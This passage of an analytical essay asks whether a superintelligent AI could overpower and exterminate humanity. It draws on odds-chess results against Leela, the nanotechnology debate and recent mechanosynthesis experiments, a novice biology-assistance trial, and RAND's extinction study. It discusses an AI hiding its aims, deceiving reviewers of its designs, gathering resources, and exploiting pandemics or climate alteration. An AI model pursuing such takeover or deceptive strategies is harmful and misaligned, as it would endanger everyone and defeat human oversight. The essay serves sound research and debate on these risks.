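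| Joel Benjamin, January 2025 | A knight | 60 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | Lost 3.5–4.5 | VnExpress |
| Hikaru Nakamura | A knight | Blitz | Won 14–2 | Kaufman |
| Hikaru Nakamura | A rook, and the first move in eight of fourteen games | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | Won 9.5–4.5 | Kaufman |
| Hikaru Nakamura | A queen | Bullet, even faster than blitz | Drew the match | Kaufman |
| Grandmasters in the world top 50, 2025 | A rook | Mostly 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 39 wins, 11 draws, 9 losses | Leela Chess Zero |
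| Seventeen players rated 1900 to 2463, November 2025 | A rook | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses | Leela Chess Zero |
| Jeffery Xiong, March 2026 | A queen, for one of Xiong's knights | 3 minutes, plus 1 second a move | Lost 14–20 | Leela Chess Zero |

Skill made up for more missing material than the Elo estimate predicted. The project says that a human now needs to be close to the level of an international master, the rank below grandmaster, to break even in blitz when Leela has no queen. That means a rating of about 2400 rather than 1500. In the queen-for-knight challenge, masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games at the speed shown in the table, and only Xiong came out ahead. The Jerusalem players had an extra rook and over an hour to think, yet nobody won a game with accuracy below 97%, as measured by Stockfish. An advantage in resources helps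 people much less if they don't know how to use it, and humanity has never practised fighting a superintelligence.

The results depend heavily on how much time the players have, though. *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025), a forum thread, reports that Leela, playing without a knight, scored 8.5 out of 9 in blitz against Fabiano Caruana, one of the highest-rated players in the world. Benjamin, who was 60 and had a much lower rating, won with an hour on the clock. In *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!*, Kaufman guesses that Nakamura would play Leela about evenly with ten minutes plus five seconds a move. *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* explains that extra time helps the weaker player much more than the one who gives up material. If this carries over to a conflict with AI, people would do far worse in a crisis that lasts hours than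 in one that lasts years.

The chess comparison could also understate the AI's chances, because a chess player can't collect extra pieces before the game starts, while an AI with time could collect money, allies and machines. One of titotal's readers objected that a superintelligence wouldn't let people discover the fight until it had secured victory. That would remove the handicap only if the AI could gather those resources without anyone stopping it.

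Leela also shows that estimates of the necessary handicap can be unreliable. Navara and Liang had almost identical ratings, but a knight looked like too big a handicap in March 2024 and clearly wasn't by December. The difference was a network that volunteers had trained specially for such games. *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* reports that such networks proved much stronger than the general one with adjusted settings. A proponent can fairly conclude that people underestimate what a better player could do with very little.

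But the improvement took practice. By December 2025 the bots had played a million games on the internet, and the project chose their openings partly by how well those openings had worked against humans. An AI would get few chances to practice taking over the world, and a failed attempt might alert everybody.

The smarter side wins only if its advantage in skill outweighs any disadvantage in resources. Chess players can work out how much material a given advantage in skill makes up for because they have played the games. Nobody knows how large a disadvantage in resources a superintelligence could overcome in a conflict with humanity.

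### What changes outside a game

Unlike the real world, chess has fixed rules, a board both players can see in full, and an agreed definition of winning. titotal thinks several of these differences favour the more intelligent side, including secret information, new technology and the chance to persuade opponents to defect. Others favour people, especially if they discover a rogue AI early. The AI might then face all the world's armies together while still relying on humans for electricity and servers.

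Arbital adds that every game takes place inside the real world. Within the rules of tic-tac-toe, a perfect machine can only draw against a human who knows the basic strategy. If the machine could get onto the internet, it might pay a bystander to punch the human. A richer world gives an intelligent agent more options, including some that nobody thought of when they wrote the rules.

The real world also contains more noise than chess. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* discusses an argument that predictions take exponentially more effort the further ahead they reach, while errors accumulate, so extra intelligence helps little beyond some point. A comment under *When do brains beat brawn in chess*, the LessWrong copy of titotal's essay, compares this to the weather. A meteorologist knows far more than most of us but would struggle to beat us at guessing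 the weather on one particular day next year. Greater intelligence might likewise give an advantage on average over a long time without deciding a particular contest. *Playing in the dark* likens shaping history to poker, where a strong professional's edge over a competent player is only about 5% of the money they bet.

Ricón shares some of these doubts. In Nintil he discusses a story in which an AI throws cupcakes at a puppy and, through a long series of planned accidents, starts a civil war in Brazil. He doubts that anyone could model the world that accurately. But he also quotes the writer Gwern Branwen's reply that small advantages can have large effects in competition, since a horse can win a race by a fraction of a second and an investor who beats the market by 1% a year can become a billionaire. The investor needs many years, though, and someone attempting to take over the world might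 get only one try.

The commenter who brought up the weather adds that controlling the whole planet's weather might take fewer resources than predicting it a year ahead. Someone with enough control can get around the noise without long forecasts, because they can watch what happens and correct it as they go. Noise is therefore a much more serious problem for a weak AI that relies on one clever chain of events than for an AI that already runs factories and armies. The harder part is for a weak AI to gain that much control.

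### How far known physics limits surprises

Ricón objects most strongly to the bolder claim that we couldn't even conceive of the winning action. The air-conditioner example works because people in the 10th century didn't know the relevant physics. He says in Nintil that we roughly do, and he thinks social science is very unlikely to have big hidden regularities for an AI to exploit. We can also predict an AI's broad aims. It would try to gain resources and protect itself, and eventually it would need to direct people or build robots. Its reasons for each step might be alien to us, but he expects the main steps to be clear.

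He makes an exception for computer systems, where attackers keep finding flaws that nobody expected. More generally, he expects surprises wherever cause and effect are reliable enough to simulate with little computation, as in games and code.

Proponents have two replies. The first, in *Strong uncontainability*, is that people in earlier centuries couldn't foresee what later ones would do, and we have no obvious reason to think ours is the first generation to know the true laws of the universe. We also understand some subjects poorly, including human psychology, and past discoveries in them have often been surprising. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* concludes that where we don't know all the rules, we can't easily set a low limit on how well an AI could do.

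The appeal to history is weaker than it looks, because the 10th century had nothing like modern chemistry, which people have tested precisely in many experiments. The same LessWrong page concedes that even an arbitrarily smart agent shouldn't be able to turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents. Future physics may well be strange, but it would matter here only if it allowed something new at the scale of factories and human bodies.

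The second reply is better because it doesn't need any new physics. *If Anyone Builds It* explains in a footnote that we know every rule of chess and Stockfish still surprises us, since nobody can see everything that follows from the rules. Likewise, the known laws of physics rule out perpetual motion but allow many machines that nobody has thought of. So Ricón has a good answer to the air conditioner example and a less complete one to the Stockfish example. His point about easy simulation still matters, because Stockfish can check millions of positions entirely in software, while an AI can't check a new machine or organism as thoroughly unless its simulations are very good.

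The two sides agree more than they seem to about an AI's broad aims. Arbital rejects the idea that we can know nothing about minds smarter than ours. Somebody who found an alien machine might recognise its power cables without knowing what the machine was for. By the same reasoning, we can predict that an AI would need electricity, computers and some way of acting on the physical world. Vingean uncertainty is a fair reason for not describing the AI's moves, but a much weaker one for not discussing what any plan would require, since proponents themselves say that this part is predictable.

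### Can anything count against it?

mukashi's charge of unfalsifiability is easiest to assess with an example from *We will be around in 30 years*. Commenters suggested that people could inspect an AGI's designs before building anything, perhaps with other AIs to help. One reply was that the AGI would fool both the people and their AIs into thinking the designs were harmless. If that answer is available against every possible defence, then no defence could ever lower the risk, and no evidence about defences would matter.

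Another commenter found a gap in this argument. Some problems have solutions that are hard to find but easy to check. People could give an AGI a thousand vaccine formulations that human researchers had already proposed, ask which would work best, and then test its choice. They would lose little if the choice was bad. Others in the thread pointed out that this doesn't make the AGI safe. But it does mean that greater intelligence helps with deception more in some situations than in others, and researchers can study which ones.

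The claim becomes testable once someone specifies the gap in ability, the handicap and the type of contest. Anyone who said in early 2024 that Leela could beat a grandmaster with a knight missing got a clear answer from the match against Navara, and a different one when Liang played the improved version. Researchers could run similar contests in negotiation or military simulations, where the players have incomplete information. None of these contests would prove what a superintelligence could do, and nobody should run the decisive experiment. Smaller tests can still support or weaken a specific claim, though not the general statement that the AI will always find a way.

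### Who has to prove what

In the dialogue *Why I don't believe in doom*, an imagined opponent points out that mukashi can't prove a quick extinction impossible. mukashi replies that nobody can prove it possible either, and that both sides are dealing only with probabilities. This is sensible, but it doesn't establish what probability to start from.

*Uncertainty about the future does not imply that AGI will go well*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a common argument between two people, Alice and Bob. Alice thinks doom is likely. Bob calls this overconfident because humans are bad at predicting the future, and he gives a much lower probability. The post argues that they may be equally uncertain but disagree about the default, meaning whether things go well or badly unless something specific happens. If failure is the default, uncertainty is a reason for pessimism.

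Critics have some reason to assume, when judging the feasibility premise, that humanity would survive unless shown otherwise. Killing every human would be very hard, nobody has ever done it, and a plan could fail at many points. A proponent could answer that humanity has never faced a far more capable opponent either.

How much proof someone needs also depends on what they want to do with the conclusion. One of mukashi's commenters suggested that even a 0.001% chance of doom would justify spending a millionth of the world's yearly output, about $80 million, on prevention. mukashi thinks that planning for the worst case also has drawbacks. Someone who fears that a hacker will break in and eat the dog might build a seven-metre wall and hire a bodyguard. Similarly, researchers who assume that an AGI would escape any box might never try to design a better one.

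### How much a missing plan should change our minds

mukashi's phrase "absence of evidence is evidence of absence" is correct as probability theory, if finding a plan would have been evidence that one exists. A worked example shows how much depends on whether people would have found a plan and published it. The numbers in it are illustrations, not estimates.

Suppose someone starts out thinking that there is a 50% chance that a feasible plan exists. Suppose also that, if one exists, there is a 20% chance that people would have found and published it by now. Then there are three ways things could stand:

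- A plan exists and people have published it: 50% × 20% = 10%.
- A plan exists and nobody has published it: 50% × 80% = 40%.
- No plan exists: 50%.

Nobody has published a plan, so the first possibility is ruled out. The other two add up to 90%, and a plan exists in 40 of those 90 points, so the probability that one exists has fallen only slightly, from 50% to about 44%.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that a plan exists, and a 90% chance that an existing plan would have been found and published. The starting probability is then 5% for an unpublished plan and 50% for no plan. If no plan has been published, the probability that one exists falls to 5 out of 55, or about 9%. In general, if *p* is the starting probability that a plan exists and *f* is the chance that an existing plan would have been found and published, the new probability is *p*(1 − *f*) / (1 − *pf*).

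The starting probability also matters, so two people who agree about how hard anyone has looked can still disagree about whether a plan exists. Someone who starts out 90% confident that a plan exists ends at about 88% if *f* is 20%, and at about 47% if *f* is 90%.

Since *f* covers both finding and publishing, it could be low even if plans are fairly easy to find. If there is a 60% chance that people would have found one, but only a third of the finders would publish, *f* is 20%. Some would keep quiet because a workable plan could help a murderer. *f* also depends on the kind of plan. Experts who looked would have a reasonable chance of finding a plan that a competent team could carry out with existing technology, but almost no chance of finding one that depends on discoveries only a superintelligence could make.

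Vingean uncertainty pushes *f* towards zero, and at zero the missing plan has no effect on the probability. This is a good defence against mukashi's inference, but it can't raise the probability. A proponent who starts at 90% stays at 90%, and needs other support for that figure, such as evidence about what an AI could design, build and deliver.

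## Designing and building something new

The design and production steps depend mainly on how far thinking can replace experiments, factories and waiting. An AI that could work out a new machine completely by calculation would need little equipment before it acted, while one that had to test hundreds of prototypes would need laboratories, materials and time, which would give people more chances to stop it.

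Molecular nanotechnology is a good test case because Yudkowsky's best-known sketch of AI-driven extinction depends on it, chemists and physicists have argued about it since the 1980s, and a few of them have tried to build it.

### Drexler and Smalley

Eric Drexler introduced the idea to the public in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. Chemists normally mix huge numbers of molecules in a liquid or gas and let them collide at random. Drexler proposed molecular assemblers, devices that would bring reactive molecules together at chosen points to control which bonds form. This is called mechanosynthesis. If assemblers could build more assemblers, there would soon be an enormous number of them.

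Richard Smalley, who won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1996, thought such devices were physically impossible. He and Drexler argued in a series of open letters, which *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduced to readers of a chemistry magazine. Smalley argued that an assembler would need "fingers" to control every atom near the reaction, and that these fingers would be too fat to fit because they would be made of atoms too. He also argued that the fingers would be too sticky, because atoms would bond to them and not come off.

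Drexler replied that he had never proposed fingers. His devices would move whole molecules, whose atoms stay attached to their neighbours, so nothing has to hold each atom separately. Enzymes and ribosomes have no fingers either, yet in living cells enzymes carry out chemical reactions and ribosomes build proteins.

Smalley objected that enzymes work in water, and chemistry in water can't produce steel or a silicon crystal. To get enzyme-like precision without water, Drexler would need a kind of chemistry that nobody knew. Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes, only computers, conveyors and positioning devices. He thought that with well-chosen molecules, a device could perform about a million operations a second as reliably as a computer's switches. Smalley agreed that pushing two molecules together would cause a reaction, but said it would usually be the wrong one.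 He suspected that only "a very, very short list" of reactions would work reliably.

He then took Drexler's failure to provide a working strategy as a tacit admission that the idea couldn't work. Letters couldn't settle whether it would, and twelve years later Open Philanthropy's *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015) still found "little consensus about its feasibility". mukashi drew much the same conclusion about AI-driven extinction from the lack of a plan for it.

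### Ten months with diamond

titotal, who played chess against Stockfish in the previous section, is a computational physicist who simulates matter at this scale. titotal (2023), in *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots*, looked into what happened when people tried to carry out Drexler's programme.

The main attempt was the Nanofactory Collaboration, which the theorists Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle led from the early 2000s. They wanted to build with diamond and similar materials, which are very strong and stiff. They planned to get mechanosynthesis to work, then assemble complex structures, then run many operations in parallel, and finally build a factory that could copy itself. They hoped to complete the first three steps by 2023 and to have nanofactories on the market by 2030.

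As far as titotal could tell, all their publications were theoretical. One paper simulated a tool that would leave a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. A tool at this scale has to form a chemical bond with its cargo and then break it at the right moment, which titotal compares to gluing your hand to a brick, gluing the brick to the foundation, and ripping your hand away. In the simulation, the better version of the tool failed to leave the carbon behind four times out of five. A later paper used a more advanced simulation and reported that the tool worked every time. titotal found this surprising but didn't know enough about the method to say which result was right.

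Only one experimental team joined the project, led by Philip Moriarty of the University of Nottingham. He told titotal that ten months of work on diamond had produced a few blurry images. The surface was hard to prepare, and when the microscope's tip lost its shape, the team had to repair it on a different material and bring it back. Without clear images, they couldn't have known whether an atom had landed in the right place. The calculations about tools for diamond hadn't predicted any of these problems. The team moved to silicon, which was much easier to work with, and managed to operate a tiny mechanical switch.

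In 1990 IBM researchers used a microscope to slide xenon atoms across a surface and spell out the company's initials. Moriarty said that by 2023 nobody had assembled even a rudimentary three-dimensional structure with this type of microscope. titotal described the research as "fairly dead" and guessed that nanofactories were at least 60 years away at the current pace, if they were possible. Proponents also had a poor forecasting record. In 1999 Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology by 2010.

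### Eighteen atoms

The research had not stopped, though. Freitas and Merkle now co-author papers from CBN Nano Technologies, a Canadian company. According to *Frontiers of Longevity Science*, the company grew out of Nanofactory Corporation, which was already at work in 2008 and which the Canadian Bank Note Company bought in 2017. A scientist at the company explains in *Molecular Tools for Non-Planar Surface Chemistry* (2025) that patent applications had replaced journal articles. titotal had looked for the work mainly in journals, and a search of published papers can miss ongoing research.

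*Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues, December 2025) introduced the company's method. An ordinary scanning tunnelling microscope moves a sharp tip over a flat surface. In the company's version, tall molecules stand on a surface and a flat silicon chip moves above them. The molecules act as the microscope's tips and also add atoms to the chip or remove them.

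In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) used the method to build with carbon. Each tool molecule carries two carbon atoms. The team brings the chip and the molecule together until the carbon bonds to the chip, then pulls them apart. If the right bond breaks, the carbon stays on the chip. Movement drives this step, without heat, light or electric current. In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) tried similar operations on bare silicon.

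| Operation | Surface | Successes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave a carbon pair in any arrangement | Bare silicon | 107 of 197 | Blue and colleagues |
| Place a carbon pair in the intended position | Silicon covered with hydrogen, except at the target | 184 of 197 | Cowie and colleagues |
| Place a second pair beside it | Same | 71 of 73 | Cowie and colleagues |
| Extend one pair into a chain of four atoms | Same | 45 of 49 | Cowie and colleagues |
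| Extend the other pair | Same | 27 of 32 | Cowie and colleagues |
| Remove a silicon atom with a redesigned tool | Bare silicon | 163 of 163 | Blue and colleagues |

These results count against Smalley's broader claim. The team put the carbon pairs where it wanted them more than nine times out of ten, in a vacuum, with no enzyme or liquid to guide them. His suspicion about the short list may still be right, since the company has shown only a handful of reactions. *Mechanosynthesis*, an article for supporters of cryonics, argues that Drexler never denied how much engineering would remain, and that he and Smalley disagreed about something more basic. Cryonicists hope that nanotechnology will one day repair frozen bodies, so they have a stake in that reading, but it describes the letters fairly. *Frontiers of Longevity Science* goes further and credits the company with resolving the question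 of feasibility, which is reasonable for single reactions but not for factories.

The largest carbon pattern contained nine pairs, or 18 atoms, compared with very roughly a hundred billion atoms in a bacterium. The team worked at four degrees above absolute zero in an extremely good vacuum. They took a new image each time they brought the surfaces a little closer, whereas Drexler's factories would perform a million operations per second.

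Errors become a much bigger problem as structures grow. Multiplying the four success rates that Cowie and colleagues report gives about a 70% chance of completing their pattern of two four-atom chains without a mistake. At 93% per step, a hundred steps in a row would succeed less than once in a thousand attempts. For an even chance of completing a million steps, a machine could make only about one error in 1.4 million steps, unless it could correct its mistakes. These figures show how far the experiments are from a factory, but they don't prove that larger structures are impossible, since living cells repair errors all the time and Blue and colleagues have removed stray silicon atoms as a first form of error correction.

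The experiments also help to show how much experimental work calculation can replace. When the team pulls the surfaces apart, either the carbon's bond to the tool or its bond to the chip can break. Cowie and colleagues calculated that the two bonds were almost equally strong, with the one to the chip slightly weaker. That suggests the carbon would stay on the tool, but it usually stayed on the chip. Their fuller simulation of the whole movement gives the observed outcome, although they published it with the experiment and not as a prediction beforehand. Better simulations can evidently get such outcomes right, but people still needed the experiment to know which simulation to trust.

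All these figures come from the company's own papers, and both of its 2026 papers are preprints.

### A million superintelligences

Human progress over the past two decades is not a direct measure of what a superintelligence could do. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, made this point in a comment on titotal's essay. He agreed that ordinary research probably wouldn't produce nanofactories soon, but he wanted to know whether a million superintelligences could invent them within a few years. If they needed ten years or more, he thought they would probably find a better way to take over.

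Kokotajlo thought there was about an 80% chance that physics allows a diamond nanofactory, and about a 95% chance that it allows a nanofactory if any material counts and it only has to be far more impressive than ordinary living things. His "wild guess" was a 50% chance that something like a very powerful nanofactory would appear at all, and about 5% that it would use diamond. titotal put the chance that a diamond nanofactory is possible between 0 and 10%, but was more than 95% confident that some self-copying machine more impressive than bacteria is possible, though titotal had no idea how much more impressive it could be.

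Kokotajlo and titotal mostly agree that physics permits something remarkable, but they differ over how long it would take to find. Kokotajlo expected a million superintelligences to come up with clever ideas easily, and thought the limit would be either computing power for simulations or experimental data to correct them. titotal expected experiments to be the bottleneck. An AI that relied on human technicians would have to work at their pace, and one that didn't would need an automated laboratory, which people would have to build first. That alone would probably take more than a few years. titotal also didn't think a million cooperating superintelligences were likely.

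Both men said they were guessing. titotal suspected that the collaboration might have achieved more if it had also studied silicon, the material with which the company later succeeded. Someone who had explored more materials in parallel might have succeeded sooner, and a large population of AIs would be good at that kind of search. But the company also needed molecules, chips and microscopes that didn't exist before, and people had to make them, however much calculation was done.

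Yudkowsky himself defends the idea by arguing that biology does not set the upper limit on what tiny machines can do. Living cells prove that physics allows ones that copy themselves from common materials. Evolution produced cells through small changes, without foresight, and each intermediate form had to survive, whereas an engineer can plan several changes that are useless until all are in place. Human engineers have already made computer chips and jet engines, which have no close equivalent in nature. It would be strange if evolution had produced the best possible designs for small machines when it hasn't for large ones.

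This is a good reason to expect that machines better than bacteria are possible. But evolution had billions of years and a planet full of organisms to test. A designer with foresight could skip most of those trials, though we don't know whether it would still need a dozen or a million.

If nanotechnology turns out to be impractical, proponents can switch to a different method, such as altered organisms. titotal's readers argued about how much confidence proponents should lose if they have to switch. One imagined a woman named Alice who insists that a ship will sink because its boilers will explode. When an expert shows that the boilers are sound, Alice says that the ship will hit a sandbar instead. She could still be right, but she should be somewhat less confident. Another reader answered that the boilers were only an example, because Alice's real theory was that a saboteur was on board.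 In that case one failed example matters less, but it still matters a little because people usually offer the examples they find most convincing. If ten of those failed, anyone should have doubts about whether the saboteur would succeed.

### How much time is trial and error?

Critics of takeover scenarios often point to the history of engineering. New technology needs experimental data, special materials, precise tools, skilled workers and repeated tests, and engineers learn much of what they know by building things that don't work. The F-35 fighter jet took about fifteen years from initial design to large-scale production, and the aircraft carrier Gerald R. Ford took about ten years to build and fit out. If a jet or a ship takes that long, these critics argue, even a very intelligent AI would need years to develop a self-copying nanofactory.

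The F-35's fifteen years could overstate or understate the time an AI would need to build a nanofactory. Governments spent part of those years on budgets, contracts and the safety of pilots, which a hostile AI might ignore. But the F-35's designers had a century of experience with aircraft and a large industry ready to supply parts. Nobody has built even a poor nanofactory, so an AI would have much less to build on.

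Physical work can limit how much time an AI saves by thinking faster. Suppose a project takes *T* years, a fraction *p* of that time goes on physical work, and an AI does the thinking *s* times faster. The project then takes *T* × (*p* + (1 − *p*) / *s*) years. If a fifteen-year project spends a third of its time on physical work, an AI that thinks a thousand times faster would still need slightly more than five years. Thinking a million times faster would save only a few more days. The numbers are illustrative, and the calculation assumes that the AI has to do all the same physical work as people did.

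Proponents mostly dispute that last assumption. A better thinker could choose better experiments and learn more from each one, so it would need fewer. It might also notice something in an old paper that human researchers had missed. This is plausible, and probably the best reply to the F-35 comparison, since human projects plainly waste many tests. But nobody knows how many tests are wasted, and the ten months with diamond suggest that some problems only appear when people handle the equipment.

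Simulation could replace other tests, but titotal is sceptical because the equations of quantum mechanics are far too hard to solve exactly for anything large, and good approximations can take days or weeks even on a supercomputer. One reader pointed out that this isn't long for a patient AI, and expected AI to find much better approximations. If so, the bottleneck could shift suddenly, and a forecast based on today's simulations would underestimate what AI could do.

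Proponents' favorite example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. In an older version of Yudkowsky's nanotechnology sketch, a superintelligence begins by solving protein structure prediction. AlphaFold went a long way towards solving it despite being nowhere near a superintelligence, so people who had dismissed that step as fantasy were wrong. However, AlphaFold learned from a large collection of protein structures that laboratories had spent decades working out by experiment. It shows that an AI can get far more out of existing data than people can, but no comparable data exists for machines that nobody has built.

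An AI could also run many experiments at once, which would reduce the physical part of the formula. If it could divide the five years of work evenly among five laboratories, it would finish in about one year. But some experiments can't start until others have finished. Cowie and colleagues could extend a pair of carbon atoms only after they had placed one, and they had to make longer chains to learn which mistakes those chains produced. Parallel work also takes more equipment and people, which makes it harder to hide.

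Critics add that having more researchers hasn't clearly sped up progress. The number of academic papers published each year has grown more than a hundredfold in about seventy years, without any clear acceleration in science or the economy. This is weak evidence about superintelligence, because adding people of ordinary ability differs from adding far more capable ones, and later discoveries may be harder. In reply, proponents can point out that costs in many industries fall steadily as firms put in more effort, which suggests that effort does matter. Even so, they shouldn't assume that a million times as much thinking would produce a million times as much technology.

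### Beginners with chatbots

The arguments so far rely on simulations, analogies and history. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, measured how AI affected people's performance in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly divided them into two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the best models then available from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together modelled work with viruses. Staff gave them no technical guidance, and the people judging their results didn't know who had used AI.

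Three of the tasks made up the core sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI completed it (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial found no clear benefit from AI, but the data are compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter to AI raising it more than two and a half times.

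Other measures favored the AI group. In the task of keeping cells alive and growing, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, people with AI were more likely to reach the step. Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They did this analysis after seeing the low completion rates, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison.

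The researchers planned the trial assuming that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would complete the core sequence. Experts and experienced forecasters in a companion study predicted 12% and 27%. Both sets of predictions were much too high even for people without AI, which suggests that experts underestimate how hard practical work is for beginners. Because so few participants succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

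Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. The models often gave wrong answers on one of the more technical tasks, and beginners may not have known enough to notice. Others may have failed to get correct answers that the models could have given. Hong and colleagues conclude that a model can be less helpful in a laboratory than its good scores on written biology tests suggest.

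The wrong answers in the trial are poor evidence about a superintelligence, which would presumably make fewer mistakes and explain things better. The models were more than half a year old when the study came out, and companies have since released much stronger ones. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. A superintelligence also wouldn't have to rely on beginners. It could hire experienced scientists, and Hong and colleagues mention several recent demonstrations in which AI systems helped trained researchers work faster. Experts can recognise a bad suggestion and ask a better question, which makes them far more useful than beginners to an AI that needs people to do physical work.

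But the trial also left out some of the hardest parts. The researchers provided a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, and let participants do the tasks separately instead of combining them into one project. Even the few who completed the core sequence didn't show that they could set up a laboratory or carry out such a project by themselves. They also followed methods that scientists had already worked out, whereas an AI that wanted a new technology would have to discover the method first.

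The trial therefore gives some support to the critics' distinction between knowing and making, but it can't show how large the gap would be for an AI that directs experts or robots. Trials with newer models and experienced staff, working on harmless unsolved problems, would give a better idea. They could compare how many failed attempts each team needed, since the F-35 argument and the replies to it both depend on that number.

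## Reaching every human being

An AI that could make something lethal would still have to get it to everybody. Killing everyone is harder than killing most people, because the survivors of an attack are usually the hardest to reach, and by then they know they are in danger.

*Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) reviews research on what might wipe us out, from asteroids to AI. A disaster could cause extinction without killing everyone at once, if the few survivors couldn't support themselves or have children. Past disasters fell far short of that. The influenza of 1918 killed between 1% and 5% of the world's population. By one estimate, epidemics that European colonists brought to the Americas killed 90% of the indigenous population, and even there many communities survived.

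### Counting the survivors

The world has slightly more than 8 billion people, so something that killed 99.99% of them would leave about 800,000 alive. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, gives this example in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025). He thinks that even a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. Every additional nine in the percentage divides the number of survivors by ten:

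| Share of 8 billion people killed | Survivors |
|---|---|
| 90% | 800 million |
| 99% | 80 million |
| 99.9% | 8 million |
| 99.99% | 800,000 |
| 99.999% | 80,000 |
| 99.9999% | 8,000 |

Three successive disasters that each killed 99% of the people still alive would leave 8,000 survivors. Those who survived the first two would probably be much harder to kill than the average person today.

A method can fail to kill someone because it doesn't reach them or because they survive it. If it reaches a fraction *r* of a population of *N* people and kills a fraction *k* of those it reaches, then *N*(1 − *rk*) people survive. A method that killed everyone it reached but missed one person in a thousand would leave 8 million of 8 billion people alive, and making it deadlier wouldn't reduce that number.

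Who survives also matters. If 800,000 survivors were scattered at random, a town of 20,000 would have two of them, perhaps strangers with no idea how to farm. If the 800,000 were instead people on islands and in remote valleys that the disaster never reached, they would still have their families, tools and food supply, and so a much better chance of recovering.

There is probably no exact number below which extinction becomes inevitable. A few thousand people living together might recover where the same number split into groups of ten would not. Recovery would also depend on how many of them could have children and whether their surroundings could still feed them. Vermeer doesn't explain where "a few thousand" comes from, and ÓhÉigeartaigh's review gives no minimum population.

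A group large enough to recover could still die out later. Vermeer's team at RAND argues that a small population without a functioning society would be far more vulnerable to the next natural catastrophe. But ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate, based on how long the genus *Homo* has survived, that natural causes have less than a 1 in 870,000 chance of driving us extinct in any given year. Early humans also lacked industry to protect them, but they were spread over a large area, and a single group in one valley would run a much higher risk. Even so, natural hazards could take a very long time to kill the survivors, and an AI that was still running and hostile would be a more immediate danger.

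### The RAND study

In May 2025 RAND, best known for its Cold War work on nuclear strategy, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* by Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon. It is one of the few serious attempts by sceptics to work out whether AI could kill everyone. Vermeer's article about the paper opens with the one-sentence statement on extinction risk from 2023, which he misdates to 2024. He says he and his colleagues set aside their scepticism and tried to describe in detail how AI could cause human extinction.

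Their hypothesis was that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat to humanity", because people are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely dispersed. If they could disprove this, AI might pose a real risk of extinction. They chose three dangers that people commonly regard as existential: nuclear war, pathogens and climate change. For each one they examined how an AI might exploit it, what obstacles it would face, and whether anyone would survive, since a collapse of civilisation didn't count as extinction. They asked only whether an AI could kill us, not whether it would want to, which makes the study unusually relevant to the feasibility premise.

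The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the RAND team's finding that there is "no plausible way" for AI to overcome the existing constraints and cause extinction through nuclear war. Vermeer explains that even if an AI launched every warhead in all nine nuclear-armed countries, the explosions, the fallout and the cold, dark years afterwards would most likely leave survivors. People live in too many places for all of them to be hit directly, and there aren't enough warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland.

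ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate that more than 5 billion people could die after a nuclear war between Russia and the United States, which would leave about 3 billion alive. Another group of scientists expects that less smoke would reach the upper atmosphere and that the effects would be milder.

The team was less sure about pathogens. They couldn't determine whether the scenario was a likely extinction risk but wrote that "we cannot rule out the possibility". Vermeer calls a pandemic a plausible extinction threat. The main obstacle is that some communities would isolate themselves as soon as they understood what was happening, and the AI would need another way to kill them. By then, the people who maintained its power supply and computers would be dying too.

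Experts disagree widely about the danger from engineered pathogens, even without AI. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that one pair of researchers considers an engineered pathogen extremely unlikely to be the main cause of human extinction, while the philosopher Toby Ord puts the risk from engineered pandemics as high as 1 in 30 over the next century.

Vermeer's team concluded that ordinary global warming would not wipe us out, even if AI accelerated it, because people would move to whatever places remained habitable, including the poles. However, they thought that deliberately altering the climate on a very large scale could, in principle, leave no habitable place. They call this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", but add that it is "unclear how AI might be instrumental in causing this effect". An AI would have to direct an enormous industrial effort while hiding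 its purpose and results. Vermeer describes all the extinction scenarios as immensely challenging to carry out.

This result weakens the argument from dispersal. Living far apart protects people from a bomb, which strikes one place, and from an infection, which has to travel from person to person. It doesn't protect them if the whole planet becomes uninhabitable. But altering a planet takes industry and time, so people would have more chance to notice and intervene.

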